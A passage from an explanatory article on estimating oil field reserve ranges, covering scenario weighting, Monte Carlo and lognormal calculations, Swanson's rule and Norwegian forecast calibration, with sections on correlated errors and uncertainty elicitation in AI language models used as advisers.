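Better data overturned the favoured concept in this case, but Smalley and colleagues report no later wells, so it isn't an example of drilling proving a rejected concept right. Companies may well have such examples in their files, but Bond points out that they are unlikely to publicise their mistakes.

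The method has two weaknesses. It treats the pieces of evidence as independent, so two red marks cut a scenario's odds against an all-green rival by a factor of 100. If both marks describe the same disturbed patch in the same survey, a factor of 10 is probably closer to the truth. (The reported fall from 0.45 to 0.1 is about what one red mark would produce.) The method also gives zero probability to any scenario that nobody listed, and no evidence can raise it. The team was confident that its 12 scenarios covered every possibility, but the procedure could not test that.

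### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Smalley and colleagues think scenarios should be given probabilities, because the company has to decide which ones deserve a detailed model and whether to develop the field, and both decisions depend on how likely each scenario is. They also found that starting all 12 scenarios at equal probabilities, instead of the initial guesses, changed the final figures only slightly. The same five scenarios ranked highest under any reasonable conversion of colours into numbers.

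Bentley and colleagues are wary of treating scenarios this way, noting that concept-based scenarios are "not 'statistical'". A team picks them by hand, so they are not a random sample of the fields that might exist, and counting them doesn't give a P90. Weighting them does, but the weights are opinions. Their presentation includes a North Sea field with five uncertainties, such as the quality of the sand and the depth of the boundary between oil and water. Combining all the options gave 324 models. They show two sets of results, with best estimates of 57 million and 45 million barrels in place, and comment that the answer is "still governed by subjective choice".

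A company doesn't need to weight its scenarios if the same development plan makes money in all of them. But if the plan makes money with an open fault and loses it with a sealed one, whoever approves the plan is betting on an open fault, even if no one has written down the odds. It is better to write them down so that colleagues can challenge them. The best reporting format probably lists each scenario separately, with its own range and probability, before anyone combines them into a single range. Including "none of these", with a probability above zero, would at least show that the list may be incomplete.

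### When AI answers agree

Bond's *Structural models* recommends, among other remedies for anchoring, having several people interpret the same data independently, an idea she traces to Bond, Shipton and colleagues (2008). An AI adviser can produce 50 interpretations in a few minutes by answering the same question repeatedly, but the method only works if the interpreters make different mistakes.

A single model often repeats its mistakes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines why *self-consistent errors* escape detection, defining them as wrong answers that the model repeats, in substance, in all of 15 further attempts. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how far agreement can be trusted in a study where 53 people on a graduate course asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models hard questions, 50 times per question. On graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1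 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and it was wrong in 48% of those cases. Participants wrote their own prompts, yet 28% of the questions produced a confident wrong answer for everyone who asked them.

Answers with more agreement were still right somewhat more often. A few of the questions may have had faulty answer keys, and some of the consistency came from the model's preference for certain option letters. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but in a small test Ding saw the same pattern in the newer Claude Opus 4.7, whose high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time.

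Asking models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models judging whether the same claims were true. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is:

**p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))**

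Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will accept 8.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces this to 7.2%, while halving each model's error rate and keeping the correlation at 0.3 reduces it to 3.7%. Improving the models therefore helps more than making the pair more varied.

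The measurements fit this. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and read their judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, the rate of shared errors rose slightly. When they used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

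Adding more models doesn't remove the problem either. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.3%. On graduate science questions without answer options, all the models tested failed on the same 12.7%. More accurate models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

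Forecasting is closer to what a reserves estimator does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. When three such forecasts agree, they are hardly better evidence than one. Shared errors also limit what one model can catch when it reviews another's work.

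### Listing instead of voting

People who consult several models usually take the majority answer, which can discard the right one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice legal questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

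That last figure is weak evidence for listing every answer as a scenario instead of voting, because 15 people guessing at random among four options would also include the right one 98.7% of the time. A list is useful only if it is short enough to act on and someone then looks for evidence to distinguish between the items. Chen's result on questions without answer options is a better guide to what a list can achieve. For about one in eight of those questions, no model gave the right answer.

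Using more models would not necessarily lengthen the list of explanations. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that models trained on similar literature may reproduce the same consensus and the same errors, and recommends using different data, starting assumptions and search methods. In AAPG Explorer, Bond similarly recommended choosing human interpreters with different backgrounds, showing them several concepts before they start, and withholding the regional context until later.

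### Asking one model for alternatives

The obvious prompt is "list every explanation that fits these data". *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this on puzzles where a computer can list all the valid answers. In one, the model sees which parts of a network respond to a disturbance in each part, and must propose wiring diagrams that would produce those responses. In another, it sees a pile of blocks from above and must propose arrangements that would look the same from that angle. The paper measured how many proposals were valid, how many were distinct, and what share of all the valid answers the model found.

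The best models found nearly all the valid answers in these two puzzles when there were a few dozen or fewer, but began to repeat themselves when there were 125 or 160.

| Model | Valid proposals | Share of 160 wiring diagrams found | Share of 125 block arrangements found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 72% | 65% |
| Grok-4 | 100% | 58% | 79% |

A user who checked these proposals one at a time would find nothing wrong with them and could not tell what was missing. In a harder puzzle about genetic rules, even GPT-5 found only 48% of the valid answers. Neither making the output more random nor asking for three times as many proposals reliably helped there. The models also tended to propose simple explanations. In one comparison on the genetic puzzle, none of the seven models found any of the more complex rules without special prompting.

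Chen and colleagues then asked for explanations at each level of complexity in turn. With this change, four of the seven models found a larger share of the explanations, and Grok-4 went from finding none of the complex rules to finding 17%. But some models did worse, including GPT-5, and DeepSeek-R1's overall share fell by 19 points. Newer models have replaced all seven, so the percentages are out of date, but it is still worth testing whether a model that gives valid answers gives all of them.

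An AI adviser on the example field needs perhaps five or ten scenarios, not 160, and the best models did well at numbers that small. But nobody can list all the valid explanations of a real reservoir. The results suggest asking separately for explanations based on faulting, slumping, deposition and chemical change, so that the model can't fill its list with small variations on a fault. Macrae's workshop suggests also asking the model to describe how each proposed structure formed. Both ideas are guesses, because the evidence for them comes from other settings.

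### AI and ambiguous seismic data

Work on AI interpretation of the subsurface has begun to deal with competing explanations, mostly under artificial conditions. *Geo-Strat-RL* (2026) is a benchmark that uses synthetic diagrams and seismic-style images to teach models to reason about geological events. It includes only a few types of event. The paper acknowledges that its images are less ambiguous than field data, and that real interpreters also use cores, well logs and regional knowledge.

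*Ranking Competing geologic interpretations via foundation-model-assisted generative hydrologic inversion* (2026) comes closer to scenario modelling. It starts with three written interpretations of the Johansen Formation, a possible carbon dioxide storage site off Norway. An image-generating model drew 1,600 versions of each, and the researchers used synthetic flow data to rank the interpretations. This automates the slow step of building many models for each interpretation. But the researchers wrote the three interpretations themselves and made one closely match the reference geology, so the true explanation was on the list from the start.

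*Artificial Intelligence for Subsurface Imaging Understanding* (2026), a review, predicts that a single sentence about the type of faulting and sediment in a region could also directly guide a model's interpretation of a seismic image. This would make anchoring very easy, because the model would interpret the image to fit the sentence. It would also be easy to run the same image with five different sentences and see which features appear every time.

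None of this measures whether an AI adviser, given one ambiguous image, would propose the right explanation at all. Researchers could find out by repeating Bond and colleagues' experiment with AI models. They would make new synthetic sections with known geology, ask each model to list every plausible explanation, and record how often the list includes the true one and how long the list is. The 2007 image would be a poor choice because it appeared in print with its answer, and both may be in the models' training data.

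## Calculating the range

The volumetric formula gives one number for each set of inputs. To get a range, the estimator has to decide how uncertain each input is and how those uncertainties combine. PRMS allows several methods for this.

### Deterministic, probabilistic and mixed methods

The *deterministic* method takes a single value for each input. A common version does this three times, with a complete set of inputs for each of the low, best and high estimates. Another divides the field into segments, usually by distance from the wells, and puts the segments in different categories of certainty.

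Each deterministic answer is based on a specific description of the field that a colleague can check. The low case might count oil only down to the greatest depth at which a well has found it, which anyone can look up in the logs. The estimator can also keep the inputs consistent with one another. PRMS notes, for example, that a field with a large volume of rock may have a low average porosity. But nobody has calculated a probability for the low case, so it depends on how cautious the estimator felt.

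In the *probabilistic* method, the estimator describes each input by a distribution, meaning a range of values and their probabilities, and states how the inputs depend on one another. The usual tool is *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws a random value from each distribution, multiplies the values, records the answer and repeats this thousands of times. The low estimate is the amount that 90% of the answers equal or exceed. Petroleum engineers have published papers on such methods since 1961, according to slides from the Society of Petroleum Evaluation Engineers (SPEE, 2019).

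PRMS says estimators typically use probabilities early, when data are most limited, and move towards deterministic estimates as a field matures. Probabilities are useful early because the ranges are wide, and people combine wide ranges badly without a calculation, as the example below shows. But two wells aren't enough to determine the shape of a distribution, so the estimator has to take it from other fields or from judgement, and the output can look more scientific than it is. PRMS calls it "critically important" to justify and document the evidence for each distribution, and tells estimators to try alternatives.

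The *multi-scenario* method combines the deterministic and probabilistic methods. The estimator builds many deterministic cases, gives each a probability or treats them all as equally likely, and sorts the resulting estimates from smallest to largest. The cases nearest P90, P50 and P10 become the low, best and high estimates, so each still corresponds to a specific model of the field. The method suits a field with a few big unknowns, such as whether a fault blocks flow, provided the estimator has included the right cases.

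SPE's *Introduction to the Petroleum Resources Management System PRMS Application Guidelines* (2024) describes a 375-page manual for estimators, with separate chapters on deterministic procedures, probabilistic estimation and adding estimates together.

### The example field with an open fault

The earlier figures of 60, 95 and 140 million barrels only illustrated the definitions. The inputs below describe a smaller field and assume for now that oil can cross the fault. They reduce the formula to three terms: the volume of oil-bearing rock, the oil in each acre-foot of it, and the share of that oil the wells will recover. The middle value of 931 barrels per acre-foot comes from a porosity of 20%, an oil saturation of 75% and a formation volume factor of 1.25.

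| Input | Low (P90) | Median (P50) | High (P10) | Factor either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock volume, acre-feet | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 2 |
| Oil content, barrels per acre-foot | 745 | 931 | 1,164 | 1.25 |
| Recovery factor | 21.4% | 30% | 42% | 1.4 |

Each input has a *lognormal* distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. A lognormal quantity can't be negative, and it has a long tail of high values. The rock volume, for example, is as likely to be less than half its median as more than double it. The AAPG Wiki, an online handbook of petroleum geology, recommends assuming lognormality as a working rule but being willing to modify it. Here the assumption allows an impossible recovery factor above 100%, but only about twice in a million draws.

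Multiplying the medians gives a best estimate of 27.9 million barrels. If the inputs are independent, their product is also lognormal, so we can calculate the range without a simulation. We take the logarithm of each factor, add the squares, take the square root and reverse the logarithm:

**exp √((ln 2)² + (ln 1.25)² + (ln 1.4)²) = exp(0.802) = 2.23**

Dividing the best estimate by 2.23 gives a low estimate of 12.5 million barrels, and multiplying it by 2.23 gives a high estimate of 62.3 million. A Monte Carlo run of 10,000 trials would put the low estimate within about 0.3 million barrels of the exact answer 19 times out of 20.

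Because the formula adds squares, the input with the widest range matters most. Rock volume accounts for 75% of the variance on the logarithmic scale. Learning the exact oil content of the rock would narrow the range only slightly, to between 12.9 and 60.4 million barrels, while learning the exact rock volume would narrow it to between 18.7 and 41.8 million. The company should therefore spend money on finding the edges of the field before paying for more laboratory work on porosity.

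The calculation also assumes that rock volume and recovery are independent. If larger rock volumes tend to come with poorer recovery, with a correlation of −0.5 between the two logarithms, the range narrows to between 14.7 and 53.0 million barrels. A correlation of +0.5 widens it to between 11.0 and 71.2 million. Two wells can't show which correlation is right, so the estimator has to choose one and should report it as an assumption.

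### Multiplying the low inputs

An estimator without a computer might multiply the three low inputs and call the result, 8.0 million barrels, the low estimate. But the field has about a 98% chance of producing at least that much, so the label "P90" is wrong. Production would fall below 8.0 million barrels only if all three inputs were low together or one were extremely low, and both are unlikely when the inputs are independent. Multiplying the three high inputs gives 97.8 million barrels, which the field has only about a 2% chance of reaching.

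The resulting range, 8.0 to 97.8 million, is too wide to be an 80% range, because it has a 95% chance of containing the true value. A bank that reads 8.0 million as P90 would expect a one-in-ten chance of a shortfall, when the chance is about one in 44.

Before simulation became easy, geologists had a graphical way around this. The method described in the AAPG Wiki is to plot the product of the low inputs at P98.7 and the product of the high inputs at P1.3 on special graph paper, draw a line between them, and read off P90 and P10. The 98.7% is exact for three independent lognormal inputs with equally wide ranges. In the example field, where rock volume is much more uncertain than the other inputs, the line gives a range of 13.6 to 57.5 million barrels, which is slightly too narrow.

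Multiplying the low inputs would be correct if all three always rose and fell together. An estimator who does this assumes complete dependence, usually without realising it.

### Adding the fault

Suppose the team thinks there is a 40% chance that the fault blocks flow. If it does, the planned wells would drain less of the field and the median would fall to 8 million barrels, with the same factor of 2.23 on either side. (The median matches the product of the low inputs only by coincidence.) A simulation first randomly selects whether the fault is open or blocked, then draws a volume from the distribution for that scenario.

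| Fault | Low, million barrels | Best | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 12.5 | 27.9 | 62.3 |
| Sealed | 3.6 | 8.0 | 17.8 |
| 60% open, 40% sealed | 5.2 | 17.7 | 51 |

The original low estimate of 12.5 million barrels has a 90% chance of being met if the fault is open, but only a 24% chance if it is sealed. Its overall chance is about 64% (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 24%), so a lender who relied on it would have a more than one-in-three chance of facing a shortfall.

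Production now has a 57% chance of falling within the original range, a 37% chance of falling below it and a 6% chance of exceeding it. Leaving out one yes-or-no question made the estimate both overconfident and optimistic, even though every input range was correct for an open fault.

To find the field's low estimate, the estimator has to combine the full distributions of the two scenarios and then find the value that 90% of outcomes exceed. Averaging the two low estimates gives a different number. Weighting 12.5 million by 60% and 3.6 million by 40% gives 8.9 million, which the field has about a 75% chance of reaching.

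The combined best estimate also omits how much production depends on the fault. The field has a 77% chance of producing at least 17.7 million barrels if the fault is open and a 10% chance if it is sealed. A company choosing how many wells to drill needs the first two rows of the table as well as the third.

### Adding ten fields

Suppose the company owns ten fields, each with the same inputs as the example field with an open fault. The ten low estimates add up to 125 million barrels, and the ten high estimates add up to 623 million. These totals give the correct 80% range for the ten fields combined only if all ten do well or badly together.

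If the fields are independent, good results in some will offset bad results in others. The 80% range for the total then runs from about 251 to 438 million barrels, treating the total as lognormal, which is a close approximation. PRMS calls this narrowing of the range the *portfolio effect*. The total would almost certainly exceed the simple sum of the low estimates.

Best estimates also can't simply be added. Ten medians of 27.9 million barrels sum to 279 million, but if the fields are independent, the total has a 79% chance of being higher, because a few very good fields raise it. Means can be added whether or not the fields are independent. Each field's mean is 34.0 million barrels, so the mean of the total is 340 million.

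Estimates for real fields usually fall somewhere between the two extremes because they share some assumptions. Suppose the estimator took the recovery factor for all ten fields from the same older field. If that field had an unusually high recovery factor, all ten estimates are too high. The other inputs are still independent.

| What the ten fields share | 80% range for the total, million barrels |
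|---|---|
| Nothing | 251 to 438 |
| The recovery factor | 212 to 489 |
| Everything | 125 to 623 |

In a single field, the recovery factor accounts for 18% of the variance on the logarithmic scale. In the total for ten fields, it accounts for about 65%, because errors in rock volume and oil content partly cancel while the error in the shared recovery factor doesn't. For a hundred fields, the 80% range for the total is within about 9% of its median if the fields are independent, but the high end is about 41% above the median if they share a recovery factor. Adding more fields doesn't reduce the uncertainty in that factor.

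An estimator who wrongly assumes that the fields are independent therefore gives too narrow a range. If the ten fields share a recovery factor, the range of 251 to 438 million has a 60% chance of containing the total, not 80%.

PRMS recommends that companies reporting reserves combine estimates statistically only up to the level of a field, property or project. Above that level, they should add up the estimates in each category and warn that the proved total may be very conservative and the 3P total very optimistic. Simple addition ignores the fact that high and low results partly cancel out across many fields. But the direction of the error is known, which makes addition safer than letting each company decide how independent its own fields are.

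### Swanson's rule for the mean

Companies often need the mean of a range, to value a field or to add fields together. In 1972, Roy Swanson of Exxon proposed a shortcut in an internal memo:

**Mean ≈ 0.3 × P90 + 0.4 × P50 + 0.3 × P10**

For the example field with an open fault, the rule gives 33.6 million barrels (0.3 × 12.5 + 0.4 × 27.9 + 0.3 × 62.3). The exact mean of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Here σ is 0.626 and the exact mean is 34.0 million barrels, so the rule is only 1% too low. The mean is well above the median, so the field has only a 38% chance of reaching the mean.

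The rule becomes less accurate as the range gets wider. If the high estimate were 5 times the median, instead of 2.23 times, its result would be 11% too low. *Discretization, Simulation, and Swanson's (Inaccurate) Mean* (Bickel, Lake and Lehman, 2011) confirms an earlier finding that the error can reach 45% for the very skewed distributions that describe field sizes across a whole region.

Bickel and colleagues object more strongly to a common extension of the rule, in which analysts treat the three values as the only possible outcomes, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. In the example field, this would understate the variance by 29%, because it leaves out every outcome beyond the low and high estimates. For typical drilling prospects, which are more uncertain, they estimate an understatement of about 80%.

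It is more accurate to use P95 and P5 instead of P90 and P10, with weights of 18.5%, 63% and 18.5%. In the example field, this makes the mean 0.2% too low and the variance 11% too low. Using a few well-chosen points can also be more practical than a simulation when the company will make another decision partway through. For example, if the company will see a seismic survey before deciding whether to drill, a simulation may need 1,000 trials of the drilling outcome for each of 1,000 survey results, or a million in all.

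### Asking a language model for a range

The simplest way to get a range from an AI adviser is to ask for one, and the adviser might reply "12 to 60 million barrels, with 80% confidence". The reader can't tell from this whether the estimate allows for a sealed fault or what it assumes about recovery, so they can't correct the range.

Models also seem to produce such numbers by habit. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work by Xiong and colleagues, who found that stated confidence is mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly a multiple of 5. Asking for several guesses with a probability for each reduced the calibration error. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a model asked for a single number can focus on the answer it already favors. One alternative it describes is to have the model spread its probability over several candidate answers, including "None of the above". For an oil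 field, the adviser could give a probability for each of several bands, such as under 5 million barrels, 5 to 15 million and so on, which would require it to state a probability for the bad outcomes.

### Reading a range from samples or token probabilities

Another approach is to ask the same question many times and use the spread of the answers. But if each answer is a best estimate, the spread may have little to do with the uncertainty about the field. An adviser could answer "about 28 million barrels" a hundred times because it assumed an open fault every time.

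Token probabilities show alternatives that the model did not write. They are awkward to use for quantities because a number usually takes several tokens, so a first token of "2" could begin 2, 27 or 279. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by asking for answers as powers of ten, such as the number of pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). They turned the probabilities of the most likely first tokens into a distribution and built ranges from it.

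With GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, 90% ranges built this way contained the truth 85% of the time, compared with 63% for the model's stated ranges. They were also wider, and on a score that penalises both width and misses, they did worse than the stated ranges at the 90% level, though better at 95% and 99%. The researchers could test this method on only one of their three commercial models because the other services did not provide enough token probabilities.

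Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model stating a range behaves as if it had access to only part of its own distribution, a different part each time. If so, averaging the ranges from repeated attempts would leave out the tails. Their mathematics suggests that a 90% range should instead run from the 5th percentile of all the lower ends to the 95th percentile of all the upper ends. This recovers the model's full distribution if their hypothesis is right, but that distribution may still be inaccurate.

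Repeated sampling is also slow. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for the same information in the model's internal activity before it writes an answer. They gave Llama-2-7B, a small open model, sequences of numbers to continue, and drew 100 answers for each. They trained small networks, called probes, to predict the spread of those answers from the internal activity. The probes identified the order of magnitude of the coming number more than 90% of the time, and their predictions closely tracked the width of the range containing the middle half of the answers.

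A probe like this would avoid the need for 100 samples, but only for someone with access to the model's internal activity. Piskorz and colleagues also trained it to match the model's answers, not the truth, so even a perfect probe would reproduce the model's mistakes. Token probabilities can reflect those mistakes too. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) reports a case in which GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities put almost all the weight on one possible state, while an independent reference calculation from the evidence favoured another.

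It isn't clear which of these signals is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that stated confidence did better than sampled probabilities in one earlier study, token probabilities did better for less common questions in another, and agreement between samples did better than stated confidence in a third. The paper also found that the ranking can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers are the same.

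### Having the model calculate the range

Like the estimator, an AI adviser can state the inputs, their ranges and how they depend on one another, then write and run a program to combine them. This avoids the mistakes of multiplying low inputs or averaging low estimates. A colleague can also change an assumption and rerun the program. If the chance of a sealed fault is 20% rather than 40%, for example, the low estimate rises from 5.2 to about 7.3 million barrels.

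The program leaves out whatever the adviser doesn't declare, such as a sealed fault. It also can't correct input ranges that are too narrow, and the adviser has to state those in much the same way as it would state a final range. If the adviser makes each input range half as wide as it should be on the logarithmic scale, the result is 18.7 to 41.7 million barrels. That range has a 48% chance of containing the true value, even if the fault is open and the arithmetic is correct.

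The program may contain errors that don't stop it from running. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) studies this problem in statistical programs written by language models. Changing a single token can replace one distribution with another that has a different spread, and the program will still run. In the example field, if the program mistakenly treats the factors of 2, 1.25 and 1.4 as one standard deviation instead of the distance to P90 and P10, the range becomes 10.0 to 78.1 million barrels. For the ten fields, putting one line of code inside a loop instead of before it can cause the program to draw the recovery factor separately for each field instead of once for all of them, which narrows the range from 212–489 million barrels to 251–438 million.

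*Calibration, Not Compilation* proposes fitting the program to data, checking whether its predictions are calibrated, and sending a diagnosis back to the model so it can repair the program. Two wells provide too little data for that. An adviser could still test its program on older fields with known production, or on a simple case with an exact answer, such as the open-fault range above. Testing on the simple case would catch the mistake about standard deviations but not a missing scenario.

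None of these studies compares stated, sampled and calculated ranges for quantities like an oil field's production, so there is no direct evidence that calculated ranges would be better calibrated. The case for calculating a range is that other people can find the errors in it. The adviser could still use sampling to choose the inputs, by proposing them in many separate attempts. Where the attempts disagreed about recovery or the fault, it could widen that input's range or add a scenario before running the program.

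## Checking oil companies' ranges against what the fields produced

The only way to tell whether a company's ranges were any good is to compare them with what its fields produced, and outsiders seldom see both. Norway is an exception. Since the mid-1990s, companies developing oil fields there have had to give the government low, central and high forecasts of production, and actual output is public. The forecasts are confidential, but the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, which collects them, has let a few researchers use them provided they don't name the fields or companies.

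### Thirty-two fields

*Production Forecasting* (Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues, 2020) uses the forecast each company made at its final investment decision, when it committed the money to develop the field. By then a company has usually settled on a plan and knows far more about its field than the owners of the example field know about theirs.

Norway approved 85 oil and gas fields between 1995 and 2017. Of these, 56 had usable oil forecasts and production data, and 32 had usable ranges for the first four years of production. The researchers shifted each forecast to start when production did, so delays would not count as forecasting errors. This favored the companies, because 69% of projects started late and the average delay was 202 days.

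| Production over the first four years | Expected from correct ranges | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Below the low estimate | 10% (3.2 fields) | 59% (19 fields) |
| Inside the range | 80% (25.6 fields) | 31% (10 fields) |
| Above the high estimate | 10% (3.2 fields) | 9% (3 fields) |
| Below the central estimate | 50% (16 fields) | 84% (27 fields) |

Roughly 30% of the fields produced less than half of their central forecast.

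Chance can't explain ten hits where we would expect 25.6. If each field independently had an 80% chance of landing inside its range, the probability of ten or fewer hits would be:

**Σ (k = 0 to 10) C(32, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2³²⁻ᵏ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹**

That is about one in 300 million. The fields aren't fully independent, since they share operators, methods and a stretch of seabed. But even if the 32 fields provided only as much information as eight independent ones, three or fewer hits out of eight would happen about 1% of the time.

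The misses point to both overconfidence and optimism. Of the 22 misses, 19 were below the low estimate and three were above the high estimate. If the ranges had been too narrow but centered correctly, about 11 misses would have fallen on each side. Almost none would have been above the high estimate if the ranges had been wide enough but set too high, assuming a bell curve.

The 31% figure is probably too harsh. To get a four-year range, the researchers fitted a distribution to each year's forecast and added the variances, which treats the years as independent. But a field with poor rock is likely to produce less than forecast every year. If the four years were equally uncertain and their production always rose and fell together, the four-year range would be twice as wide.

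A later study, *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts* (2022), avoids this problem. Nesvold and Bratvold collected forecasts for 71 fields that started production between 1995 and 2020, partly by repairing entries that the first study had discarded because of misprints and errors. They mostly used the companies' own ranges for cumulative production. After four years, about half of the outcomes were inside the range, about 40% were below the low estimate, and almost 70% were below the central one. Half is probably the fairer figure, but correct ranges would have contained the outcomes for about 53 of the 66 fields with four years of production, instead of about 33.

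Nesvold and Bratvold also separated the two faults. They lowered every forecast by the average shortfall to remove the optimism, then recounted the outcomes that fell inside the ranges. The share hardly changed, because about as many fields newly exceeded the high estimate as no longer fell below the low one.

Early government guidelines did not specify what probability the "low" and "high" estimates should have, so some companies may not have intended them as 80% ranges. That could explain some of the poor coverage, but not why so many fields fell below the central estimate. The low estimates were also too high under any definition of "low", since 19 of 32 fields failed to reach them.

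### Honest mistakes or exaggeration?

Bratvold and colleagues consider two explanations, which they call delusion and deception. In delusion, forecasters believe their numbers. They take what psychologists call the *inside view*, forecasting from the details of their own project without asking how similar projects turned out. Each possible setback looks unlikely, so they assume that things will mostly go to plan. They could learn from past projects how often something goes wrong, even though nobody can predict which problem a particular field will have.

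The second explanation is that people exaggerate to get a project approved. Teams inside a company compete for money, and a higher production forecast makes a project look more profitable. As Nesvold and Bratvold point out, the people responsible may also have moved to other jobs by the time production starts, so they may never have to answer for the forecast.

The main evidence for exaggeration is a link with oil prices. Bratvold and colleagues drew a smoothed curve of the average shortfall by year of approval and compared it with the price of Brent crude. Forecasts were more optimistic when prices had been low. Price explained about 5% of the variation in the curve with no delay and 57% with a three-year delay. They reason that low prices make projects less profitable, so a team needs a higher production forecast to win approval.

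This is weak evidence, because the smoothed curve rises and falls roughly once, and two slowly changing series can easily look related when someone tries several delays. In a later test on individual fields, described below, the oil price two years before the decision did not help predict the bias. In that later work, Nesvold and Bratvold also thought it plausible that *high* prices would make forecasts too optimistic, which is the opposite relationship.

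Selection could also produce the link without any dishonesty. Suppose every field a company is considering would produce 100 units, but estimation errors put half the forecasts at 80 and half at 120. If the company approves only fields with forecasts above 110, every approved field will fall short of its forecast by 17%. When prices are low, a field needs a higher forecast to be worth developing, so the approved forecasts will contain larger errors on average. This effect is sometimes called the winner's curse.

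Equipment limits can also make an honest forecast too optimistic. Suppose the wells on a field could produce either 5,000 or 15,000 barrels a day, with equal probability, and the company builds a platform that can process 10,000. A forecaster who averages the two outcomes will predict 10,000 barrels a day. But production will be either 5,000 or 10,000, an average of 7,500, because the platform can't process more than 10,000. Nesvold and Bratvold note that pipes and processing equipment do limit production in this way.

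*Production Forecasting Optimism* (2015), a paper on reservoir modelling, ranks human bias first among the causes of shortfalls, followed by sparse data and then software that optimises well placement. The software's effect may resemble the winner's curse. If engineers place wells where a model shows the best rock, their forecast depends on the model being right in those places.

The Norwegian data can't be used to work out how much each cause contributed, because they don't record what anyone believed or how a company rewarded its staff. Bratvold and colleagues do rule out bad luck, a popular excuse. If luck were the explanation, roughly as many fields would have produced more than forecast as produced less.

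### More modelling, no lasting improvement

In the mid-1980s, when one of the researchers worked on a large Norwegian development, the forecast was a single number for each year and nobody talked about uncertainty. Between 1995 and 2017, the number of papers published each year on probabilistic production forecasting grew by more than 600%. Staff at Equinor, Norway's largest operator, have written 59 papers on probabilistic methods since 1995.

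The forecasts improved for a while and then got worse. On the smoothed curve, the average shortfall fell from about 50% for fields approved in 1996 to zero by 2008, then rose back to about 50% by 2017. (The end of the curve is less reliable because the newest fields had only one to three years of production.) Coverage was below 80% in every approval year and showed no meaningful trend. In Nesvold and Bratvold's larger data set, optimism also got worse over the three decades, if anything.

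Bratvold and colleagues contrast this with weather forecasting, where seven-day forecasts had become as accurate as five-day forecasts were 22 years earlier. Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, and they track their accuracy. Oil companies have to wait years, and many never make the comparison. *Applying Calibration to Improve Uncertainty Assessment* reports that many people in the industry recognise the value of comparing forecasts with results, but few do it systematically.

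### A forecast built from abandoned fields

The usual remedy for the inside view is *reference class forecasting*, which predicts a new case from the outcomes of similar past cases. To see how well it would have worked in Norway, Nesvold and Bratvold built a simple forecast from 19 abandoned fields, whose whole production histories are known. It has four steps:

1. Rescale each old field's history so that its lifetime and its total production both equal 1. This leaves only the shape of the curve, showing how quickly production rose and how slowly it declined.
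2. Average the 19 shapes, giving more weight to fields close in size to the new one.
3. Stretch the average curve to the lifetime that a field of the new field's size would normally have, and scale it to the total amount the company expects to recover.
4. Multiply the cumulative forecast by 0.4 to get the low estimate and by 1.6 to get the high estimate.

Suppose a company expects to recover 100 million barrels, and the average curve puts 30% of production in the first four years. The central forecast for those years is 30 million barrels, with a range of 12 to 48 million.

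This forecast uses no seismic data, well logs or simulation of the new reservoir, but its average error was close to zero and its ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should have. It beat the companies' forecasts in every year from the second to the tenth, on a score that penalises wide ranges and distance from the outcome. It did so even though most of the 19 old fields began producing before 1995, with older technology.

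Nesvold and Bratvold call it a "zero skill" forecast, but it still relies on the company's geologists and engineers for the total, which is 100 million barrels in the example. Only the timing and the width of the range come from the old fields. The result therefore shows that companies expected the oil to come out too quickly and were too sure about it, not that 19 old production curves can replace a reserves estimate. The factors of 0.4 and 1.6 are also rough estimates from past data, so the good coverage of the ranges is less impressive than the accuracy of the central forecast.

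Choosing a reference class requires judgement. Norwegian fields are large, offshore and expensive, and an onshore field with two wells might develop quite differently. A narrower class resembles the new field more closely but has fewer members, and three past cases are too few to estimate a figure that one field in ten should fall below.

### Correcting the companies' figures

A company can keep its own model and correct the output. Nesvold and Bratvold tried two ways to do this. The first takes only the company's central forecast and multiplies it by three separate factors to get new low, central and high estimates. They chose the factors so that production would match the new central forecast on average, with about 10% of fields below the new low estimate and 10% above the new high one.

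| Years of production | Factor for the low estimate | Factor for the central estimate | Factor for the high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 1.13 |
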